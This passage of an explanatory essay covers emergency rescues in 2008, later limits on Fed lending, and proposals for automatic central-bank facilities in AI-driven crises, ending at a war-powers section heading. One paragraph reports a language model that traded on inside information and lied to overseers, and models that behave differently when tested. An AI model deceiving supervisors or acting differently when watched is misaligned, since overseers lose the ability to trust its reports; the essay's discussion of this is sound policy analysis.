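A trading halt gives people minutes or hours, but a government usually needs days to agree on a financial rescue. In the first days of the September 2008 crisis, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or Fed) used powers that Congress had granted in the 1930s for other purposes. They then asked Congress for $700 billion. Congress approved the request two weeks later, after the House of Representatives had first voted it down.

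### Lehman, AIG and the money-market funds

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. The weekend before, American officials had hoped that the British bank Barclays would buy Lehman and guarantee its debts. British law required Barclays to consult its shareholders about a purchase that large, and the British regulator declined to waive the rule. Paul Tucker writes in *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks* (2020) that this ended the proposal. Tucker, who then worked at the Bank of England, rejects the charge by some American policymakers that Britain was to blame for the collapse. He has an interest in saying so, but the New York Fed had also been unwilling to lend to Lehman.

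By Tuesday the insurer AIG was running out of cash. It had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities, and as those securities lost value it had to hand over more and more collateral. At nine that evening the Federal Reserve (2008) announced that the New York Fed would lend AIG up to $85 billion for two years. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above Libor, a benchmark for lending between banks, so AIG would pay more than 11%. AIG pledged all its assets, and the government took 79.9% of the company. On 8 October the Federal Reserve authorised up to $37.8 billion more.

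The legal authority was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, Congress added it in July 1932, at the Fed's request, so that creditworthy borrowers who could not get adequate loans elsewhere could borrow from the Fed in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Sastry (2018), in *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, concludes from the legislative history that its framers wanted the Fed to be able to lend directly to the real economy. AIG's debts to Wall Street were far from that purpose, but the wording covered any "individual, partnership, or corporation". In 1991, with the 1987 crash in mind, Congress had also removed a limit on collateral that kept most securities firms from borrowing. A loan needed the votes of at least five governors, and the Fed's board had only five members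 that week, so any one of them could have blocked it.

The next problem was money-market funds, which invest in short-term debt and promise savers that a share will always be worth one dollar. One, the Reserve Primary Fund, owned $785 million of Lehman's debt. On the day of the AIG loan, it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents. Investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds within about a week. The funds then stopped buying the short-term debt that many companies relied on to pay wages and suppliers.

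On Friday 19 September the Treasury offered to guarantee money-market funds for a year. Congress had provided no money for this, so the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had set up in the Gold Reserve Act of 1934 to steady the dollar's exchange rate. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds* explains that the Act lets the Treasury secretary deal in gold, foreign exchange and "other instruments of credit and securities" with the president's approval. The announcement also links the trouble in the funds to volatility in exchange markets, presumably to satisfy the Act, though few people would have made that connection a week earlier.

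President George W. Bush approved up to $50 billion that Friday in the *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2008). Ten days later, he approved the detailed terms in the *Memorandum for the Secretary of the Treasury* (White House, 2008), which replaced the first one.

The Treasury's first announcement guaranteed everything investors held in the funds. Bankers complained that their customers, whose deposits were insured only up to $100,000, would move their money into funds with an unlimited guarantee. The Treasury corrected this by restricting the guarantee to amounts that investors already held at the close of business on 19 September. PLANADVISER's *Treasury Opens Guarantee Program for Money Funds* gives this limit and the trigger for the guarantee, a fall in a fund's value below $0.995 per share. The healthier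 funds paid a fee of 0.01%, according to CCBJ's *U.S. Treasury Department's Temporary Guarantee Program For Money Market Funds*.

The $50 billion backed an industry of more than $3 trillion, so it could not have covered a general collapse. But withdrawals slowed sharply, no fund ever made a claim, and the Treasury collected about $1.2 billion in fees.

### The House votes no, then yes

The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion on 20 September. Its draft was about three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing what the Treasury secretary did with the money. Congressional leaders added oversight and other conditions, and to save time they put the text into a bill that was already before both chambers. The Clerk of the House's *Final Vote Results for Roll Call 674* (2008) still lists the bill under its old title, on tax relief for members of the uniformed services and volunteer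 firefighters.

The House rejected the bill on Monday 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of Republicans and 95 Democrats voted against it. An election was five weeks away, and most of the constituents who called their representatives opposed the bill. The Clerk records the vote at 2:07 p.m., less than two hours before the stock market closed. ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008) reports that by the close the Dow had lost 777.68 points, or 6.98%, its largest fall in points up to then, and the S&P 500 had lost 8.79%. Trading never stopped because the market-wide threshold for a halt was still 10%.

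The New American reports that the Senate passed a revised bill two days later by 74 to 25, and that the revision raised the limit on deposit insurance to $250,000 and extended dozens of expiring tax provisions. The House approved it on Friday 3 October by 263 to 171, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 681*, and Bush signed it the same day. The "yes" side had gained 58 votes since the House's first vote, 32 from Democrats and 26 from Republicans. In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendments to H.R. 1424* (2008), one member argues for the bill while calling it bitter medicine.

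The stock market's fall on Monday surely moved some votes in Congress, but so did the tax provisions, and more than a third of the House still voted no. The four-day delay probably did less damage than people feared. Share prices kept falling after the bill passed, and the Dow lost 18% the following week.

The Treasury also departed from the plan it had put to members. It had asked for money to buy troubled mortgage securities from banks, but on 14 October it announced that it would spend $250 billion on shares in the banks themselves, and by December it was lending to carmakers. The Act defined troubled assets broadly enough to allow at least the purchase of bank shares. Congress's slow, legitimate decision thus became another predelegation, which officials used for a new purpose within two weeks of the vote.

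Congress kept some control over the last $350 billion, which it could block by passing a joint resolution within 15 days of the president's request. If Congress did nothing, the money became available, whereas under the War Powers Resolution a president is supposed to stop fighting if Congress has not acted by the deadline.

### How Congress answered

Congress withdrew one of the borrowed powers in the rescue law. Section 131, reprinted in the U.S. Code as *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*, required the Treasury to repay the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any money it spent on the guarantee and barred the Treasury from using the Fund for such a guarantee again.

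The ban lasted until March 2020, when investors again pulled money out of money-market funds as the pandemic spread. On 18 March the Fed offered loans to banks that bought the funds' assets. On 27 March Congress suspended the ban until the end of the year. To avoid repeating the mistake of 2008, it limited any new guarantee to what investors held on the day before the announcement. The Treasury never offered a guarantee, because the Fed's lending had already slowed the withdrawals.

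Congress narrowed section 13(3) in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* connects the change with the loans to single firms such as AIG. The Fed may now lend only through a programme open to a broad class of borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's prior approval. Business Law Today's *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* adds that the Fed may not lend to insolvent borrowers or set up a programme to help one company avoid bankruptcy. Finance Train's *Dodd-Frank Act* reprints the requirement that the Fed send two congressional committees a justification within seven days. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress kept the five-vote rule and the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances".

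The Fed could not make the AIG loan today because Congress has since limited its emergency lending. The Federal Reserve (2020) presents those limits as part of a bargain in which Congress also gave the government a way to wind up a large failing financial company in an orderly manner. Nobody has yet used this procedure on a firm of AIG's size, so it is hard to know whether it would work over a weekend.

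The House passed bills in two successive Congresses to restrict section 13(3) further, but neither became law. The Congressional Research Service quotes Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, as saying that such limits would "essentially repeal" the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. Her successor, Jerome Powell, wanted the Fed to keep the freedom to respond "flexibly and nimbly".

Experience since then suggests that getting the Treasury's approval takes very little time. The Fed obtained it for its first facility of the pandemic on 17 March 2020, and again over a weekend in March 2023 after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The requirement puts a cabinet member on record as responsible, which seems well worth a delay of a few hours.

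Courts were a much slower form of accountability. Starr International, a large shareholder in AIG, sued the government over its 79.9% stake in the company. In 2015 a judge found that the Fed had no legal power to take the shares but awarded Starr nothing, since shareholders would probably have lost everything in a bankruptcy. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that Starr had no standing to bring the claim, so whether the Fed could legally take the shares was still unsettled almost nine years after the loan.

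### Swap lines and the standing repo facility

Central banks turned some of their improvised lending into *standing facilities*, which are open at all times on published terms. The dollar swap lines are the largest example. In 2007 European banks were short of dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. That December the Fed began sending dollars to the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Swiss National Bank in exchange for euros and francs of equal value. The two sides agreed to reverse each exchange later at the same rate. The ECB lent the dollars to its own banks and would bear the loss if one of them failed.

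Amounts outstanding on the Fed's swap lines passed $580 billion in December 2008. The Fed let the lines lapse in February 2010 and reopened them three months later, when Greece's debt crisis spread. On 31 October 2013 it made them permanent with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

The first of these lines opened in 2007, four months after dollar funding became scarce. When the pandemic hit, the six central banks already had the lines in place. On Sunday 15 March 2020 they cut the price of the dollars by a quarter of a percentage point and offered loans of up to 84 days. Four days later the Fed added temporary lines for nine more central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Drawings rose from $45 million on 18 March to $206 billion a week later and $349 billion on 1 April, and peaked at about $449 billion in late May.

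The Fed had no such arrangement at home for lending against US government bonds. It makes these loans through *repo*, in which it buys bonds from a dealer or bank for cash, and the seller agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. On 12 March 2020 it offered up to $1.5 trillion of extra repo loans over two days. Dealers wanted far less, and total repo loans outstanding were about $440 billion on 18 March. The bond market did not recover until the Fed began buying government bonds in huge amounts, more than $1 trillion by mid-April.

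In July 2021 the Fed made repo lending permanent as well. Under the standing repo facility, approved dealers and banks can borrow overnight against government bonds and some mortgage bonds at a rate the Fed sets in advance. The Fed limited the total to $500 billion a day until December 2025, when it removed the limit. Borrowers still have to ask for the money. Some people now propose a triggered facility for faster crises, which would start without a request.

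### Tucker's tests

Tucker became deputy governor of the Bank of England in 2009 and has since tried to work out when elected governments may properly hand such powers to officials nobody can vote out. His answer appears in short form in Tucker (2016), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?*. A legislature should delegate a task to an independent agency only if all of these hold:

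- Society has settled what it wants from the policy.
- Lawmakers can state the objective reasonably clearly.
- Delegation makes a promise more believable, because politicians would be tempted to break it.
- The agency will not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses.

Tucker adds that when legislators delegate to an agency, they should set its purpose, its powers and most of its procedures. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion and disclose enough for lawmakers to judge it. Everyone should also know in advance what happens if the agency reaches the limit of its powers but could still do more to contain a crisis. In his slides for *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) suggests that elected politicians might formally extend those powers for a time. The agency should consult elected politicians before doing anything that is within its powers but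 that nobody foresaw.

The AIG loan does badly on these tests. Congress had set no clear objective for emergency lending, the Fed had published no principles for loans to insurers, and AIG used government support to pay its trading partners in full, which was a major decision about who benefited. Officials briefed Bush and congressional leaders before the announcement, but the law did not require them to. The money-fund guarantee does better on the test of responsibility, because an elected president signed it, but worse on the test of purpose.

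The 2010 reform meets more of the tests. Tucker says he objects to the Treasury's veto less than some people do, and he compares it to the British rule that the Bank of England must ask the chancellor before going beyond its published framework. He notes the oddity that the American Treasury secretary isn't elected either, and he finds the democratic approval in the secretary's duty to consult the president.

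The standing repo facility passes easily, because its terms are public, the collateral is very safe and any approved firm can use it on equal terms. The swap lines are harder to judge because, although their terms are just as clear, the Fed chooses which countries have one, and that choice matters a great deal to a country without one. The Fed offers the lines under section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, which covers foreign exchange, so it does not need the Treasury approval that Congress began requiring in 2010.

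Tucker's firmest rule is that a central bank should never lend to a firm it knows is "fundamentally bust". Suppose a firm has assets of $90 and owes $100, half due tomorrow and half next year. If it goes bankrupt today, every creditor gets 90% back. If the central bank lends it $50 against $50 of good collateral, the firm pays tomorrow's creditors in full. When it fails later, the central bank keeps the collateral, which leaves $40 for the remaining creditors, who are owed $50 and so get 80% back. The central bank has lost nothing, but it has moved money from the later creditors to the earlier ones, which Tucker regards as a decision for elected politicians.

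Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, later defended the refusal to rescue Lehman in much the same terms, but the economist Laurence Ball argues in a 2018 book that the Fed could and should have lent. Who is right depends on what Lehman's assets were worth, which no one could establish over a weekend. In *Tucker, Paul*, a review of Tucker's book, Baltensperger (2018) makes the general point that such principles are easy to write down but much harder to apply.

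A legislature may also be unable to act. Tucker considers what he calls the Hamiltonian objection, that if Congress is paralysed and the public is in danger, the officials who can save people should do so. He replies that the burden must then fall on the elected executive, but admits that he has no good answer if the president supports the rescue privately and cannot say so in public. He advises planning for as many cases as possible beforehand, so that officials seldom face this choice. In June 2020 Tucker warned that the Fed and the ECB were again standing in for governments that could not act promptly.

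### Did the rescues do more good than harm?

Business Law Today describes the Fed's emergency lending in 2008 as now "widely regarded as extremely successful", and the immediate evidence supports this view. The run on money-market funds slowed within days of the guarantee. AIG met its obligations, and the government reported an overall gain of about $23 billion when it sold its last AIG shares in 2012.

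Profit is a poor measure, though, because the main objection is about *moral hazard*, the tendency of people who expect a rescue to take more risk. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2007 that lending freely to banks after a panic "penalises those financial institutions that sat out the dance", in a letter that Tucker quotes. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied that the world had at least as much to fear from "moral hazard fundamentalism". Both nevertheless accepted lending to a sound bank that was only short of cash.

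The traditional remedy comes from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist. OMFIF's *Lender of last resort regimes must improve in wake of Credit Suisse* (2024) summarises it as lending early and without limit, to sound firms, against good collateral and at a higher rate than in normal times. The high rate discourages firms from relying on the central bank, but it can also deter sound banks, which may fear that borrowing will make them look weak. Tucker blames this stigma partly on central banks that have a reputation for lending to insolvent firms.

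Money-market funds provide the clearest evidence of what happened afterwards. They had a guarantee in 2008, but their investors ran again in 2020 and the Fed rescued them again. Some investors may have stayed in risky funds because they expected help. A 2014 reform also contributed to the run. It allowed funds to charge for withdrawals or suspend them once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, so investors hurried to leave before a fund reached that level, another example of the magnet effect. Regulators dropped the rule in 2023.

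The economist John Cochrane (2016), responding to Tucker, argued that risk-takers must be convinced that the "fine words in the boom" will hold in an emergency. Few governments have convinced them. Days after King's letter, the Bank of England lent to the mortgage bank Northern Rock. In March 2023, American regulators protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those with far more than the insured limit of $250,000. The Fed also offered other banks loans against government bonds at face value, when many of those bonds were worth less. The programme complied with the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act because it was open to all eligible banks and the Treasury had approved it, but it was more generous than anything Bagehot recommended.

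## Proposals for automatic central-bank support in AI-speed crises

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada think facilities that lend only on request, like the Fed's standing repo facility, will be too slow once AI systems manage banks' cash. They want central banks to add a *triggered facility*, which provides support automatically when a preset condition is met.

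They worry particularly about a bank's treasury department, which makes sure the bank can pay what it owes each day. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, says the treasury is already one of the largest users of AI in banks. He forecasts a crisis in which programs react within seconds and lenders withdraw funding within minutes or hours, while the official response takes days or weeks. No AI-driven crisis of this kind has happened yet.

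### A game of running or staying

Danielsson thinks a bank maximises profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and cares mostly about survival on the remaining day. On that day, acting early limits a bank's losses. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model the choice to run or stay after a shock as a game among a very large number of small investors, some human and some AI. Investors run by selling assets or withdrawing funding. A crisis occurs when the share who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. If θ is 0.3, the system survives as long as no more than 30% run.

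An investor who runs ends up with zero. An investor who stays pays a cost *c*, such as the cost of financing the position, and receives *b* if there is no crisis. Staying therefore earns *b* − *c* if the system holds and loses *c* if it doesn't. Nobody knows θ exactly, and each investor has a slightly different estimate of it. The share of investors that are AI is μ. An AI investor who tries to run always succeeds, while a human succeeds only with probability *p* and otherwise ends up as if she had stayed. A crisis then happens whenever resilience is below this threshold:

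θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everybody tried, which is all of the AI investors plus a fraction *p* of the humans. The ratio *c*/*b* is the lowest chance of avoiding a crisis at which staying is still worthwhile. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5:

| AI share of investors (μ) | Share who get out if everybody tries | Threshold (θ*) |
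|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.2 |
| Half | 75% | 0.3 |
| All | 100% | 0.4 |

In the middle row, an undecided investor has no idea how many others are trying to run, so she treats every outflow from zero to 75% as equally likely. To stay invested, she needs a 40% chance that the outflow stays within the system's resilience, which must then be at least 0.3 (40% of 75%). A system with a resilience of 0.25 would survive with no AI investors but fail if half were AI. If every resilience from 0 to 1 were equally likely, replacing all the humans with AI would double the chance of a crisis, from 20% to 40%.

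### What the result depends on

In the formula, speed only affects how many investors succeed in leaving. No investor moves before another, although Danielsson and Uthemann explain the result partly by investors' wish to get out first. If humans always got out too (*p* = 1), the threshold would be 0.4 however many investors were AI. A banking app that reliably let people withdraw could therefore make the system as fragile as an AI investor does. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, without needing AI.

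In the model, humans and AI also face the same costs and rewards, and an investor who runs receives the same amount however late she leaves. In a real panic, late sellers get worse prices, which would probably make everyone run sooner. A more questionable assumption is that AI investors are "rational maximising agents" who work out what the others will do and choose the best response.

Danielsson and Uthemann also consider how information affects runs. Better estimates of θ leave the threshold unchanged but make behaviour all-or-nothing, so fewer investors run needlessly when the system is sound and almost all run when it isn't. Shared information is more dangerous, because AI investors that rely on the same data and similar models may give it so much weight that the same level of resilience can produce either calm or a run, depending on what each investor expects the others to do. Danielsson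 and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably make markets calmer from day to day but make the rare crises worse.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested AI investors in a similar game, where each decides whether to take its money out of a mutual fund early. Some learned by trial and error using Q-learning, a method already common in trading programs. Others were large language models that reasoned about the problem in words.

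The Q-learning investors mostly acted together. When the fund could default, they often withdrew even when staying would have paid better, because a few bad losses strongly influenced what they learned. The language models avoided this mistake, but in the range where either calm or a run was possible, they formed different beliefs about each other despite identical instructions, and only some withdrew. Once each model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's condition, they behaved much as the theory predicts.

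These results only partly support the model. Language models may be less likely to run at the same time than Danielsson and Uthemann fear, at least without a common signal. Q-learning programs may also respond badly to a central bank's promise, because they learn from gains and losses, and a program whose data include no rescue has no basis for predicting one.

The formula doesn't include a central bank, so it can't by itself support the case for a triggered facility. As an illustration that isn't in the paper, suppose investors expect the facility to cover half of what they would lose by staying through a crisis. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.4, the facility pays them 0.2 in a crisis. They will then stay if the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least 25%, rather than 40%, and in a market with only AI investors the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Because fewer investors run, the promise prevents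 some crises without the central bank paying anything, but it also creates moral hazard.

### Support that starts without a request

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes a facility that gives banks automatic access to cash and securities once market indicators reach a threshold. Large non-bank firms might need access too. The central bank would set in advance the acceptable collateral and the *haircut*, the amount by which a loan falls short of the collateral's value. The paper doesn't specify an indicator, a threshold or a limit on the lending, although those choices would determine most of the cost.

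Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* that requiring a human to approve each intervention could make a crisis more likely. A private AI system that predicts help will arrive late has a reason to run now. If the central bank is known to step in after prices fall by a certain amount, the system has no reason to choose a strategy that pays only after a larger fall. They compare this with short-term interest rates, which a central bank can often keep in place just by announcing them, since traders know that it can and will intervene.

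A central bank can enforce its interest rate because it creates the money that banks lend each other overnight, but it can't set a minimum price for collateral just by lending against it, which weakens the comparison. In March 2020, for example, the Fed's repo loans weren't enough, and it had to buy bonds. To limit a fall in prices, a triggered facility would probably have to buy assets or lend against them at a fixed value, and the central bank could lose money if prices never recovered.

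Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a more ambitious version called a strategic AI facility. The central bank's own AI would look for weaknesses, simulate several responses when a crisis began, and carry out the best one. It would act alone or with a human *on* the loop, who watches and can stop it. This delegates much more than a published threshold, which legislators can read and debate, because they can't know in advance what an AI system will choose. Tucker's test that an agency publish the principles guiding its discretion would be very hard to meet.

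Automatic lending already exists on a small scale. In the euro area, a bank that ends the day overdrawn at its central bank automatically gets an overnight loan, against collateral and at a higher rate than usual. The trigger is one bank's account balance, so there is little to dispute, but it is much harder to choose an indicator for a whole market.

### Direct links, official AI and monitoring

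To design a good trigger, a central bank has to know how private AI systems would react to it. Supervisors now rely mostly on reports, inspections and conversations. Danielsson and Uthemann propose *AI-to-AI links*, which would use a common software standard to let an authority's AI ask a bank's AI what the bank would do if, for example, bond prices fell by 5% or the central bank offered a certain loan. The authority's AI would add up the answers from all the banks, send back the combined result and ask again. The Bank of England did something similar with people in its "system-wide exploratory scenario" of 2024, but the links would allow many more rounds in much less time. In a crisis, officials could use them to compare a loan with a bailout before choosing either.

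The main doubt is whether the answers would be honest. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests. A bank's AI could learn to recognise a supervisor's questions and give reassuring answers. Supervisors could compare the answers with what the bank did later, but only for shocks that had happened.

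The links require authorities to have capable AI of their own. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that many authorities could build it, and expect them to partner with private companies. Confidentiality laws often prevent authorities from pooling their data, so the two suggest *federated learning*, in which each authority trains a model on its own computers and shares only the resulting numerical weights. They think it is practically impossible to recover the data from the weights. That seems too confident, since computer scientists have reconstructed training data from shared model updates in some experiments.

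Danielsson's slides raise the more serious problem that authorities that buy their systems from the same few companies as the banks will share the banks' blind spots. When all the systems agree, people will take the agreement as evidence that the systems are right. NORAD's matching displays misled people in the same way in November 1979. Danielsson cites the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception.

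The last proposal, monitoring, is the least risky. Firms would list each of their AI systems in a registry, along with the department that uses it, its supplier and how it was trained. If many treasury departments used the same company's model, supervisors would know where a joint run might begin. The registry would be useful even if Danielsson and Uthemann are wrong about the speed of future crises, though it would give officials few ways to respond once a run had started.

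The proposals leave quite different amounts to people at the time:

| Proposal | Decided beforehand | Runs by itself | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered facility | Indicator, threshold, borrowers, collateral and haircuts | The start of support | When writing the rule; later only if the rule allows it |
| Strategic AI facility | The AI's goals, training and powers | Simulations, and possibly the choice of response | By stopping the AI, if someone is on the loop |
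| AI-to-AI links | Software standard and permitted questions | Questions, answers and simulations | When deciding what to do with the results |
| Authorities' own AI | Model, supplier and data | Analysis of the financial system | When checking the analysis and acting on it |
| Monitoring | What firms must report | At most, the collection of reports | At every decision |

### Known triggers and new kinds of crisis

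Firms would study a published trigger and try to profit from it. Danielsson and Uthemann reply that secrecy isn't necessarily the answer, because a facility can discourage a run only if investors know about it. If it works, investors don't run and the central bank seldom has to lend, so moral hazard stays low. They accept that a poorly designed facility would invite gaming. In his slides, Danielsson calls the rulebook for individual banks "an unusually good target for AI to optimise against" because it is known and fairly fixed. A published trigger would also be known and fairly fixed, so a good design might be hard to achieve.

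Suppose the facility opens when bond prices have fallen 10%, and lends $95 against a bond that has fallen from $100 to $90. A fund with many such bonds could gain by selling a few to push the fall from 9% to 10%. It could then borrow $5 more per bond than it would get from a sale, and if the fund failed, the central bank would hold collateral worth less than its loan. Lending $80 per bond would remove this opportunity, but it would also provide less cash to a sound firm that needed it.

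A rule may also work badly in a crisis that its designers didn't foresee. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) note that financial crises are rare and each is different, which makes them hard for AI to learn from. They use this point to argue against relying on AI to prevent crises, but it also applies to fixed thresholds, as in August 2015, when the share index was out of date.

In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson suggests releasing money while private AI systems are still deciding whether to pull out. Acting that early makes the trigger harder to get right, because it would have to respond to early signs of trouble, which produce more false alarms than later ones.

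Some false alarms would do little harm. If a fake video starts a run on a sound bank, the bank needs cash at once, and an automatic loan can arrive before anyone shows that the video is fake. But if the bank is insolvent, the loan favours the creditors who withdraw first, as in Tucker's example. These cases are hard to distinguish with a trigger based on market prices. Danielsson also warns that a cyber attack on payment systems could stop the central bank's money from reaching the firms that need it.

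### Who would bear the losses

If a borrower fails and its collateral doesn't cover the loan, the central bank takes the loss. Taxpayers bear it indirectly, because central banks normally pass their profits to the government. Danielsson and Uthemann rely on collateral and haircuts to limit this risk. They don't say who should approve the facility, which is a serious gap because whoever set the threshold would decide, perhaps years ahead, how much public money to risk and on which firms.

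American law might prevent the Fed from offering such a facility to non-banks. The Treasury secretary would have to approve it beforehand, and officials would struggle to declare "unusual and exigent circumstances" before a crisis has begun.

A legislature could reduce the problem by publicly approving the trigger and a ceiling on lending, and by limiting each automatic loan to one night. Officials would then have a day to decide whether to continue. If they did nothing, the lending would stop, the same default as in positive control. The limit suits loans to sound firms against good collateral, since the central bank can largely undo those by not renewing them. It would help much less with asset purchases. It would also create a deadline, and investors who expected officials to end the support might withdraw their money shortly before it.

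### Official advice and trials by autumn 2026

Official bodies share much of Danielsson and Uthemann's concern but have mostly recommended more familiar remedies. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to check whether circuit breakers and collateral rules for derivatives could cope with crashes caused by AI trading. It also called for more information from hedge funds and other non-banks.

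In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, asked authorities to collect better data on the use of AI, review whether existing rules were adequate, and improve their own skills and tools. On 10 June 2026 it began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. This advice overlaps with Danielsson and Uthemann's proposals on monitoring and official AI.

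The Bank of England has come closest to addressing the question of speed. In April 2025, its *Financial Stability in Focus* still relied largely on firms' own risk management and the supervision of individual firms to deal with AI in banks' main decisions. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations, including tests of whether AI agents would sell together in a falling market.

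In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action, which is close to Danielsson and Uthemann's view. But she wants to study different safeguards, including giving AI agents goals that reflect public policy, and market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI. She didn't propose automatic lending. Her most immediate concern was cyber attacks, and UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports that the Bank's July stability report also gave them more prominence.

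Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that kill switches would work, because people may not know how the financial system would function with an important AI system turned off. This is a good objection to stopping one system on which many firms depend, but it applies less to a short market-wide trading halt, which American exchanges used four times in March 2020. But a halt doesn't provide a bank with money to pay its debts, so the Bank of England would still need a way to lend quickly.

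In *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), Peltonen and Sánchez Serrano, two officials at the European Systemic Risk Board, include competition policy among their remedies. More AI suppliers could make firms less likely to all react alike, which would reduce the need for a rescue. This would take years, though, and new suppliers might train their models on much the same data.

No central bank appears to have adopted or tested a triggered facility of this kind by early October 2026. The closest current work is *Project Logos* (2026), a simulation launched on 4 June by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It puts language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS also plans to study how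 the models behave under stress and which interventions change their behaviour. The results could help a central bank choose a trigger, but the project does not involve lending or the AI systems that banks use.

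## Legal deadlines that force a political decision: war powers and Iran sanctions

Legislators and diplomats have set deadlines for wars and sanctions that work like an automatic overnight loan, which lapses unless officials renew it. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who starts fighting without Congress has 60 days to get its approval or stop. Under Resolution 2231, which the UN Security Council passed in 2015, the sanctions it was lifting from Iran would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If nobody decides anything, the *default* is that the war should end and the sanctions should return. Both deadlines recently expired in cases involving Iran, the sanctions deadline in September 2025 and the war deadline in May 2026.

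### The sixty-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto, during the last years of the Vietnam War. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains how the clock works:

1. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
2. He must stop using those forces within 60 days of the date on which he submitted the report or should have submitted it, whichever is earlier, unless Congress authorises the operation.
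3. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

A president who reports at the last moment therefore has 62 days. But only he can order the troops home, and the law sets no penalty if he doesn't.

Congress also gave itself the power to end a war sooner by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president doesn't sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not use votes of this general kind to overrule the executive. Presidents have since treated such resolutions as having no legal force. A joint resolution avoids the problem because it goes to the president, but he can veto it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In practice, a war goes on if Congress does nothing, although the 1973 law was meant to end it in that case.

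The deadline has led to a decision at least once. In October 1983 Congress passed a law that authorised US Marines to stay in Lebanon for 18 months and set 29 August as the date from which the original deadline had been running. President Ronald Reagan signed it but denied that he needed permission. The compromise gave him more time than the original deadline allowed and settled the argument about the starting date.

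Later presidents found ways around the deadline. Bill Clinton reported the start of NATO's air war over Kosovo on 26 March 1999, so his 60 days ended on 25 May. On 28 April the House of Representatives rejected withdrawal by 290 votes to 139, rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2, and tied 213 to 213 on authorising the bombing. But Congress voted money for the operation in May, and the bombing lasted 78 days. The Justice Department argued the following year that Congress had authorised the operation by paying for it, even though the War Powers Resolution bars that inference unless a spending law explicitly gives permission. Members of Congress who sued Clinton lost, largely because the judges thought Congress itself could have stopped the war.

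Barack Obama's 60 days for the Libya operation ended on 20 May 2011, while American drones were still firing missiles in a NATO campaign. His administration told Congress in June that the American role didn't amount to "hostilities", because the mission, the danger to American troops, the risk of escalation and the force used were all limited. The New York Times reported that senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had disagreed. The House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but on the same day refused to cut off most of the funding. The campaign continued until the end of October.

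In both wars, Congress made the evasion easy by never taking a clear position. Its members could complain about the operation without being responsible for approving or ending it.

### The clock in the 2026 war with Iran

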